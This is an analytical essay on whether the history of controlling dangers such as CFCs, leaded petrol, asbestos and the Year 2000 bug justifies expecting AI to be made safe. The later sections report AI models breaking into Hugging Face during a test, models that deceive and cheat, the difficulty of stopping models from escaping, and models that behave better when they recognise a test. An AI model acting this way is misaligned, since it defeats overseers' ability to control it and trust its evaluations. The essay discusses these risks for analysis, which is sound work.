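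Hopeful news can also encourage people to act. MacKinnon, Davis and Arnocky (2022), in *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior*, randomly assigned 140 North Americans to read one of two invented magazine articles. One gave reasons for hope, such as conservation work that was saving endangered species. The other presented environmental decline as inevitable and said it was too late to act. Readers of the hopeful article felt 0.42 points more optimistic afterwards on a five-point scale. More optimistic participants were more likely to plan green purchases and to donate their payment for the study to the World Wildlife Fund.

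The effect on donations was tiny. The researchers' estimates imply that the hopeful article, by making people more optimistic, raised the share who donated by two or three percentage points, and only 17 people donated at all. No group read a neutral article, so the gloomy article may have caused the gap by discouraging people, who had little reason to give money after reading that nothing could help. The hopeful article described conservation efforts that were working, which readers could take as a reason to support them. News that somebody else is about to solve the problem could have a different effect.

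MacKinnon and colleagues also measured support for geoengineering, meaning large engineering projects to counteract climate change. Supporters were more likely to donate and to plan green purchases. They should have been less likely to do either if belief in technical remedies generally replaced personal effort. The result may only reflect that some people care about climate change and favour anything that might help.

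Experiments on specific climate technologies come closest to testing for moral hazard, because researchers tell people about a remedy and measure whether their support for cutting emissions falls. The results are mixed, but most are reassuring. In a 2017 study of 984 US adults, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that reading about some ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air made climate change seem less threatening, and that people who felt less threatened were less supportive of policies to cut emissions. This pattern was stronger among conservatives. The effect was indirect, however, and in some cases the same information also increased support in other ways, partly offsetting the loss.

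Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. Christine Merk and colleagues studied more than 650 people in Germany and reported in 2016 that those who learned about a plan to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere did more to offset carbon emissions than those who hadn't. They did so even though solar geoengineering should be a more tempting excuse to do less, since it promises to lower temperatures without any cut in emissions.

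The largest of these experiments, published by Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo in 2024, had a similar result. Some of its 2,284 American participants read about solar geoengineering, while others read about climate change in general or an unrelated topic. The researchers measured donations of real money to climate charities, clicks on petitions, support for a carbon tax and plans to cut emissions. They found no significant difference between the groups on any of these measures, and their data were precise enough to count as evidence against an effect of any meaningful size.

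This may be because a drastic remedy can make a danger seem worse. Someone who learns that scientists are considering spraying particles into the sky may conclude that the situation is desperate. News about AI safety research could have the same effect on people who had never taken the danger seriously, because they would learn that experts are spending their careers on it.

These experiments are better evidence about the effect of news than of a long-held belief. Somebody who has assumed for decades that science will solve such problems may already be doing less as a result, and reading a page about a new technology would hardly change how much they do. The experiments do make it unlikely that brief reports of progress in AI safety would cause a sudden loss of support for regulation.

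### Where the comparison with AI is weakest

People have experienced climate change but not AI catastrophe. More than half of the Australians in Mackay and colleagues' study had been through a flood, bushfire, heat wave or other extreme weather in the previous year. American opinion on the causes of climate change has also been stable. In every Pew survey since 2016, between 45% and 53% of adults have blamed it mainly on human activity. Many people have thought much less about whether scientists can control AI, so news of a remedy might change their minds about AI more easily than it does about climate change.

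Climate change is also gradual, and a late or partial remedy still helps, so Pew could sensibly ask whether technology will solve "most of the problems" within 30 or 50 years. That question makes little sense for human extinction, because a partial solution could still fail to prevent it. People who have learned from climate change to expect slow improvement may expect the same of AI without noticing the difference.

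Political loyalty affects answers about climate change more than answers about AI. In 2026, 75% of US Democrats and 21% of Republicans said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity, a gap of 54 points. The parties' views on AI have been moving apart, but the gaps are still much smaller. In the EU, 35% of citizens wrongly thought in 2024 that climate change was mostly natural, nine points more than in 2021, according to Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology*.

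People also have different reasons to hope for a technical solution to climate change than to AI risk. The alternative is often to limit climate change by flying less, eating differently or paying more for fuel, so faith in technology can save a person money and trouble. With AI, the main alternative is for companies to develop it more slowly, which most Americans already say they want. That would require little sacrifice from most people, so a wish to avoid sacrifice is less likely to explain the belief that scientists will make AI safe.

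A final difference is who makes the remedy. AI companies do much of the research on making their own systems safe, while most makers of solar panels don't mine coal. People are evidently willing to look to an industry for help with a danger it has caused. In 2023, 55% of Americans told Pew that the energy industry could do a lot to reduce the effects of climate change, a higher share than for any other group Pew asked about. But a solar company can make money by taking customers from coal companies without their cooperation, while an AI safety method depends on the company that builds the system.

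## How earlier technological dangers were brought under control

People who expect scientists to remove a new danger often point to old ones that are gone. In five well-known cases, effective action came between about three and more than eighty years after the first warning. In the sixth case, airline travel, investigators kept finding new causes of crashes, and the wait for action on each was often between a few months and a few years. Scientists gave the first warning in at least half of the six, but other people usually had to force the remedy, and some scientists helped to delay it.

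The table covers six cases: chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans), recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms), airline travel, leaded petrol, asbestos (a fire-resistant mineral), and the Year 2000 computer problem. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often people bring such dangers under control. "Effective action" means rules or repairs that greatly reduced the danger. Some dates are a matter of judgment.

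| Case | Who found the danger | From first warning to effective action | Harm before then | What technical work did | What law, liability or public pressure did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | University chemists, 1974 | 13 years, to the Montreal Protocol of 1987 | A thinner ozone layer, with a yearly hole over Antarctica | Explained and measured the loss; supplied substitutes | US aerosol ban, then a treaty with trade restrictions |
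| Recombinant DNA | Biologists in the field, 1973 | 3 years, to US guidelines in 1976 | None known | Secure laboratories and weakened bacteria | Conditions on research grants; fear of lawsuits; a city's temporary halt |
| Airline travel | Crash investigators, pilots and engineers | Often months to a few years for each cause | Thousands of deaths | Found causes; improved aircraft and warning devices | Official investigations, licensing and groundings |
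| Leaded petrol | A chemist, 1922 | About 50 years in the US, 99 worldwide | Deaths of workers; damage to children's brains and adults' hearts | Measured lead in people; made cars that needed unleaded fuel | Clean-air rules, court cases and a UN campaign |
| Asbestos | A British factory inspector, 1898 | About 85 years to tighter British controls, 101 to a full ban | Deaths from lung disease and cancer, still about 3,000 a year in Britain around 2000 | Linked dust to disease; supplied substitutes | Compensation claims, unions, television and finally bans |
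| Year 2000 problem | Programmers, by 1971 | About 25 years, to mass repairs in the late 1990s | Minor errors with bills, records and bank cards | Found and corrected faulty dates | Regulators' deadlines, disclosure rules and lawsuits |

### CFCs and recombinant DNA

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, invented CFCs in 1928 to replace poisonous refrigerants. In the early 1970s, according to IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), Paul Crutzen and others warned that nitrogen from human activities could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* describes how Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer too. They calculated that the gases would drift upwards intact until sunlight broke them apart and released chlorine,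 each atom of which could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs in aerosols before anyone had measured any ozone loss from them. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case studies from the European Environment Agency, dates the ban to 1977, several years before most of Europe took similar action. CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans, because manufacturers already had other propellants, than in refrigerators and foams, which still depended on them.

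In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The European Environment Agency (2003) credits this discovery with triggering the international measures, but it only partly explains them, because governments had agreed on a framework treaty two months before the report appeared. When they signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. The protocol at first required industrial countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Farman notes in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that in March 1989 ministers accepted the need for a complete phase-out.

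DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had resisted regulation for years but endorsed international limits in 1986. It was working on substitutes, which would sell better once CFCs were restricted. The Montreal Protocol also limited trade with countries that refused to join, so they would have lost business by staying out.

Nearly 99% of the banned ozone-depleting substances are now out of use, according to the World Meteorological Organization's statement *Ozone layer recovery is on track, helping avoid global warming by 0.5°C*. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly. NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, gives the official 2022 estimates, in which ozone returns to its 1980 level in about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Outside the Antarctic region, scientists still have low confidence in the limited evidence that recovery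 has begun. The forecast of full recovery assumes that countries keep to the rules.

Farman thought the world had escaped by "good fortune rather than good judgement". Crutzen explained part of that luck in his 1995 Nobel lecture. If the chemical industry had built its products around bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine, an ozone hole could have formed everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to understand it.

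Biologists acted faster on recombinant DNA, partly because they controlled the work themselves. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. Scientists at a 1973 conference published a letter about such risks, and in July 1974 Berg and ten others called for a voluntary pause on some experiments. About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger.

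The scientists at the meeting recommended that riskier experiments be done in more secure laboratories, using bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Lawyers there had warned them that they could face lawsuits if somebody fell ill. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines, and laboratories that broke them risked losing their grants. That summer the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents reviewed their safety.

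No known illness has come from an escaped recombinant organism, but it is unclear how much danger the precautions averted. Later experiments on mice suggested that a tumour virus was much less infectious when bacteria carried its DNA than on its own, and by the early 1980s the US National Institutes of Health had relaxed most of its rules. If the original fears were exaggerated, the Asilomar conference is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, but not that they can remove a real danger. Its organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so the precautions dealt only with accidents, not deliberate misuse.

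### Airline travel

Airline travel has become steadily safer for decades. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by a factor of about 39, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

Much of this knowledge came from crashes. In January 1954 a Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up near the Italian island of Elba and killed all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of modifications without knowing the cause. Flights resumed in March, and in April another Comet broke up and killed 21 people. British government researchers then put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, which showed that metal fatigue was to blame. Engineers learned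 this from failures that each killed dozens of people, while most of the industry carried on.

Governments made airlines use what investigators learned. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, the US Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration and put it in charge of air traffic. The agency later required devices that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and Congress required devices that help aircraft avoid each other, each shortly after a deadly crash.

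Aviation safety regulation can still fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the American regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. Regulators around the world grounded the model only after the second crash, but they could then do so within days because every airliner needs their permission to fly.

### Leaded petrol and asbestos

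Midgley also found that adding a compound called tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and companies began selling the compound in the early 1920s. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that in 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about the risk, Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had done any experiments.

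In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey plant died within days, some after violent hallucinations, and New York State banned leaded gasoline. The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925 that lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale University, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be almost everywhere before the public noticed. An industry executive called the additive an "apparent gift of God". An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers and garage and factory workers, found no good grounds for a ban, and urged the government to keep investigating.

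The government did not. Needleman and Gee write that the additive's makers funded and conducted all the research on it for the next forty years. The makers' leading toxicologist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in people who did not work with the additive and concluded that it was natural and harmless. Another health expert published an unsigned editorial vouching for the fuel's safety without revealing that its maker was paying him. Scientists therefore both warned and reassured the public, and the reassurance prevailed for decades.

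A substitute for leaded petrol was available all along. In 1921 Midgley drove a car on a blend of petrol and alcohol and praised the fuel to fellow engineers. But alcohol was expected to be less profitable, and by 1925 he and his employer were denying that any alternative existed. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol.

In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people had hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than before the industrial revolution. Under pressure from environmental lawyers, American regulators began to limit lead in petrol in the 1970s, and a federal court upheld their rules in 1976. Efforts to reduce smog also helped. New cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruined the converters, so carmakers needed unleaded fuel. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* dates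 the end of most American sales to 1986 and the European ban to 2000.

Poorer countries took longer to stop using leaded petrol. *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a press release from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), reports that 117 countries still used it in 2002 and that Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021. It cites an estimate that the bans prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. The figure comes from modelling and UNEP led the campaign for the bans, so it is best read as a rough indication of scale. Even if the true number were a tenth of that, the delay would have killed millions of people.

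Asbestos took even longer to bring under control. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* traces the first British warning to Lucy Deane, a factory inspector with no medical training, who reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers. A French inspector counted about 50 deaths among textile workers in 1906, and by 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A British government study published in 1930 found lung scarring in 66% of those employed for at least 20 years and in none of those employed for less than four. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969.

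Asbestos diseases develop slowly, which made the danger easy to doubt. Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes the dust, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. Factories became less dusty in the meantime, so companies could always blame the deaths on old conditions and say the new ones were safe. Visitors also met healthy pensioners who had worked with asbestos all their lives, but not the colleagues who had died.

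Richard Doll, an epidemiologist, found in 1955 that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the result. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked mesothelioma to asbestos, sometimes after only months of exposure. The decisive push in Britain came from a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked at an asbestos plant for a few months. Doll and others criticised the documentary as unscientific and emotional. The government responded to it by carrying out the recommendations of an inquiry that had reported three years earlier, and then lowered the permitted dust levels further. A ban on all asbestos took effect in 1999.

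Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that the Netherlands would have avoided about 34,000 of the 52,600 asbestos victims expected between 1969 and 2030 if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when most experts accepted the link to mesothelioma, instead of in 1993. By that estimate, nearly two-thirds of the harm came from failing to act on existing knowledge. Most uses of asbestos had substitutes by the 1970s, and some American refineries had used mineral wool since the 1940s. But asbestos was cheap because its makers did not pay the full cost of the illness it caused, and industry cartels worked to keep substitutes out of the market.

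### Two readings of the Year 2000 problem

Early programmers often stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer could treat 2000 as 1900. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about this in print in 1971. Small failures began long before 2000. In 1992, a 104-year-old woman in Minnesota received an invitation to kindergarten because a computer had read her birth year, 1888, as 1988. In 1997, a Michigan grocer sued its cash register supplier because the registers crashed when customers used cards that expired in 2000.

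Most organisations began serious repairs for the Year 2000 computer bug only in the second half of the 1990s. Bank regulators set deadlines, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission told companies to disclose how ready they were. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the threat was always small.

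Test results and the faults that programmers missed are evidence that the year 2000 computer problem was a real danger. Tests before the deadline repeatedly found systems that would have failed. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until May 2000, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. An American spy satellite system lost the ability to process images for several hours. If faults like these survived years of checking, many more would have occurred without it.

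The argument that the Y2K computer problem was a false alarm rests on countries and businesses that did little to prepare. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet neither had serious trouble, and neither did many small businesses that made no preparations. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because those countries and businesses often depended less on computers and could use software that others had already repaired. They still count against the worst predictions, such as long power cuts and a collapse of the banking system. Much of the equipment that people feared would stop turned out not to use the year at all.

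The evidence suggests that the fault was real, that leaving it alone would have caused costly disruption in payrolls, banks and government offices, and that some of the spending was unnecessary. It does not suggest that the repairs prevented a collapse of civilisation. The episode differs from the other five cases because everyone knew exactly when the damage would occur, so no company could justify delay by calling for another decade of research.

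A prevented disaster and a false alarm look alike afterwards, so the best way to tell them apart is to look at what happened to people who went unprotected. The American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976 is a clearer example than the Year 2000 problem. Officials feared an epidemic and planned to immunise the whole country, according to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Only 40 million of about 200 million people got the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. The vaccine could not have protected the other 160 million, so the alarm was almost certainly false.

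### Beyond the famous cases

The largest collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings*. The 2001 volume contains fourteen case studies, including asbestos and CFCs, and concludes that authorities clearly ignored early warnings and even "loud and late" ones. The 2013 volume adds leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and other cases.

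These volumes show how delay happens, but not how often. The first volume covers fourteen well-known hazards, chosen after their harm was established, all of which governments had once regarded as harmless. A danger removed at the design stage would not have qualified. The volume does list a few examples of early action in the United States, such as the aerosol ban and a restriction on sheep meat in the food chain that may have helped the country avoid mad cow disease.

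Many of the contributors had taken part in the events they wrote about. Farman wrote the chapter on ozone, and Greenberg, who helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases, co-wrote the one on asbestos. The European Environment Agency is open about this and says it wanted people who knew the cases well. For the second volume, the editors consulted the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of health scientists whose founders included Irving Selikoff, a leading researcher on asbestos disease. People so closely involved know the evidence in detail, but they may be less inclined to see an alarm as exaggerated.

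The editors looked for alarms that had proved false. For the first volume, they invited industry representatives to suggest examples, but none proved to be a false alarm. The Year 2000 problem came up as a candidate, but they did not pursue it. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to compile 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

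| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

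Only four cases qualified as false alarms, and only two of those, saccharin and food irradiation, involved a technology. The others were the swine flu campaign and a decision to plant extra corn because of a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions.

That conclusion depends heavily on the definition. The claim that the measles vaccine causes autism was false and did harm, but it is not among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. It would count in a measure of how often warnings turn out to be wrong. Some of the other ten unregulated alarms were real dangers, including the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The true number of false alarms on the list could be anywhere from about five to more than forty, depending on how the uncertain cases turn out.

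In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that the reviewers also called risks real without evidence of harm. Cox argues that they sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. The list gives this complaint some support, since it classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

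The review is better evidence about the people who dismiss warnings. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation, who presumably chose examples they thought were strong. Yet the list includes acid rain, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, all of which are real. Critics were still calling ozone depletion a false alarm in 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol.

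### What made control easier

Danger was easier to control when people could measure it. Satellites and ground stations tracked the ozone layer, and blood tests showed lead levels in children falling as the lead came out of petrol. But with asbestos, nobody could tell for decades whether a cleaner factory was safe. People could measure a danger without fully understanding its cause. In 1854 the physician John Snow persuaded London officials to remove the handle of a water pump because people who drank from it were dying of cholera. Thirty years later, Robert Koch announced that he had found the bacterium responsible.

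Limited failures helped when someone was required to investigate them and had the power to order changes, as in aviation. The deaths of workers in 1924 should have prompted the same response to leaded petrol, but the investigation was brief and the industry took over the research. Public attention faded, and although lead kept building up in people's bodies, it caused no dramatic accident to revive that attention.

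Having a substitute made it cheaper to act on a danger, sometimes with quick results. Nitrites protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, but they can also form substances that cause cancer. In the late 1970s American regulators ordered producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of the cancer-causing substances. Asbestos and leaded petrol also had substitutes for decades, but companies had little reason to switch until the law or the market changed.

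Having few producers made rules easier to negotiate and enforce, as with CFCs, but it did not guarantee action, and a large company that dominates an industry also has the money and influence to resist. A single company, Chisso, caused the mercury poisoning at Minamata. Doctors officially identified the disease in 1956 and attributed it to the factory's waste, but the government did nothing to stop the pollution, and Chisso used the process responsible until 1968.

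Six main cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most. The Year 2000 repairs succeeded although thousands of separate organisations had to make them, perhaps because the fixed deadline made up for the lack of central control. Enforcement, though, clearly separates the British asbestos rules of 1931, which factories could ignore without fear of punishment, from the rules that worked. The Montreal Protocol still needs enforcement. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again.

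## Whether past success is a reason to expect AI to be made safe

The famous cases support a prediction about AI only if AI resembles them in the right ways. Set out in steps, the argument from past success is:

1. Earlier technologies brought serious dangers.
2. Scientists and institutions brought those dangers under control.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that mattered.
4. So scientists and institutions will probably make AI safe.

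### Testing the premises

The first premise is true, but few of the earlier dangers were on the scale of an AI catastrophe. Leaded petrol and asbestos killed huge numbers of people but did not threaten to end civilisation. The ozone layer is a better example for optimists, because unlimited use of CFCs would eventually have harmed health and crops worldwide. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology that could destroy civilisation, and nobody has removed that danger. Nuclear-armed states still hold thousands of warheads, and everyone else depends on those states' leaders not to use them.

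The second premise holds for all six famous cases if "under control" means eventually and in rich countries. Institutions deserve more of the credit than scientists, because governments, courts and campaigners usually had to force the remedy. People who cite these cases are also choosing from dangers that have mostly gone away. Climate change, antibiotic resistance and computer crime also come from technology, and all three continue although scientists understand them well. Computer crime may be the closest to AI. After half a century of security research, attackers still break into well-defended systems because, unlike asbestos, they adapt and look for whatever the defenders have missed.

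The third premise is the hardest to judge. AI has some of the features that made earlier dangers easier to control. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and the break-ins of 2026 were limited failures that outsiders could study. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident about five weeks after OpenAI announced it.

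AI risk is much harder to measure than lead exposure, which doctors could detect with a blood test, and inspectors can't enforce a limit on something nobody knows how to measure. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher giving personal views in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that no company has made public safety claims covering all the important questions about losing control.

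### The case for expecting success

Some defenders of technological progress see safety as one of its products. For most of history, disease, fire and famine could kill anyone at any age. The inventions that reduced those dangers brought new ones, such as boiler explosions and car crashes, which people then worked to reduce. Early cars had no seat belts, and some early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation. Later generations began to demand that products be tested before sale, as medicines now are. On this view, AI is ahead of the usual schedule, since researchers were already testing for many kinds of harm when chatbots were new.

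This history is a good reason to expect people to work on the problem, but a weaker reason to expect them to finish in time, because for most of that history they learned what was dangerous from deaths. Those who tell the history this way are often urging other enthusiasts to take AI's risks seriously and look for solutions, rather than predicting that they will succeed.

The best-known defence of the third premise is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread only as fast as people and organisations can change, and that people can stay in charge of it. A normal technology can still have large effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. A business will want to see an AI system do well at minor tasks before trusting it with major decisions, so people should discover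 dangerous tendencies while little is at stake.

A year and a half later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected human and organisational change to set the pace, although they expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They regard alignment as only one of many defences, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. If they are right, people could avoid a catastrophe without scientists solving alignment. Their argument therefore supports confidence in institutions more than the expectation of a scientific solution.

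Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that the comparison with earlier technologies has limits. They wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly and may wipe out humanity. Both sides agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that safety therefore can't depend only on how developers train their models. They also agreed that AI matching people at all kinds of mental work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Much of their dispute is about how soon such AI will arrive.

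In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay is popular because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting this too. That may explain why people read the essay, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a more technical reason for hope in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that slowing AI down in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can observe these faults in systems that people still control. He calls the models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.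 But he was arguing for slower development, because he doubted the work would be done in time at the current pace.

Companies already use a version of the argument from past success for their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the company's experience with earlier models as one of four reasons for thinking that its models have no serious, widespread and undetected misalignment. Older language models are a far better comparison for new ones than asbestos is. But the older models were less capable, and Anthropic lists as one limit of its assessment that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

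### What a record of successes can prove

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for predicting the next result from a series of earlier ones. Suppose that every dangerous technology has the same unknown chance p of ending in success, and that before looking at any cases we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the chance of success in the next case is:

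∫ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result equals the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Ten successes in ten cases give 11/12, or 92%, and seven in ten give 8/12, or 67%.

The answer depends on which cases a person counts and on what that person calls a success. The six famous cases show how much difference the second choice makes:

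| What counts as success | Successes | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|
| People brought the danger under control in Britain or the United States | 6 of 6 | 88% |
| People brought it under control worldwide | 5 of 6 | 75% |
| People brought it under control before it did serious harm | 2 of 6 | 38% |

Asbestos fails the worldwide test because Russia and several other countries still mine it. Only recombinant DNA and the Year 2000 problem pass the test in the last row, whether control came before the harm, and the original fears about recombinant DNA may have been exaggerated. That test is the right one for a danger that could kill everyone, since control after the harm would be useless. But a person could object that the harm in the other four cases was never going to kill everyone, and that people might have acted sooner if it had been.

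The choice of cases matters just as much. Someone who thinks that nothing in history resembles a machine able to outwit people has no cases to count, so the rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 50%. That figure comes entirely from the assumption that every value of p was equally likely to begin with, so it contains no information about AI.

Even a 92% chance of success would not be reassuring, because it leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure, more than a million times the risk of dying on a commercial flight. If each new generation of AI is a separate trial, the risk also accumulates. After ten successes in ten trials, the chance under the rule that the next ten all succeed is only 11/21, or 52%.

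Amodei would reject the calculation for another reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says it is fundamentally wrong to think of building AI as rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can see what the models are doing and whether they hold back a dangerous one. Laplace's rule can't take such choices into account because it assumes that every case has the same chance of success. But this objection also weakens the argument from past success, because if the outcome depends on what people do about AI, what other people did about CFCs is little evidence of how AI will turn out.

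The record is also biased, because a past extinction would have left nobody to count it. The campaign group PauseAI similarly argues in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, but that nobody could have lived to see such a prediction come true.

If 100 civilizations on different planets each develop ten dangerous technologies, and each technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 35 civilizations will survive (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If the chance is 1%, about 90 will. In both cases, the survivors will look back on ten successes in ten, although each technology was ten times as dangerous in the first case.

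Philosophers disagree about whether people can treat their own survival as evidence in such a case. If they can, it favours the lower risk, but only by about 90 to 35, or 2.6 to 1. This bias affects only dangers that could have killed everyone, so it doesn't distort the record on asbestos or air crashes. For the larger dangers, near misses are more informative because people survive to report them. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Counting 1983 only as a year without nuclear war would omit this near miss.

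### If the first failure is final

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers will not have the usual chance to learn from their mistakes. Engineers can test safety methods on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the methods will have to work the first time somebody builds a system that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. If they are right, the history of aviation gives little reason to expect AI to be made safe, because investigators made flying safer by studying wreckage.

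Defenders of gradual correction reply that AI is unlikely to go from harmless to unstoppable in one step. If it becomes dangerous gradually, some systems will do limited damage first, and people can study them. The events of 2026 fit this expectation. Models attacked other organisations' computers, but nobody was hurt. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both then reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Amodei and Anthropic's staff also learned a lot over the summer about how models misbehave.

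The same events count against one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, where they expect businesses not to give a system responsibility until it has earned their trust. Customers' caution can't prevent an accident at the developer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, when nobody had decided to trust them with anything.

The disagreement is mainly about whether lessons from weak systems will hold for strong ones. A method for stopping a model from escaping could succeed every time with models that lack the skill to escape, then fail with the first one that has it. Engineers face this problem when they build a bridge larger than any before it, but they have well-tested theories of how steel behaves under load. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a model's goals change as it becomes more capable. Limited failures like those of 2026 make it less likely that the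 first failure will also be final, but they can't rule it out, and nobody can calculate how much less likely it has become.

### Faults that tests can miss

Most of the earlier dangers behaved the same whether or not anybody was watching. A well-known exception became public in 2015, when American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model could also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, without anyone having programmed it to. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

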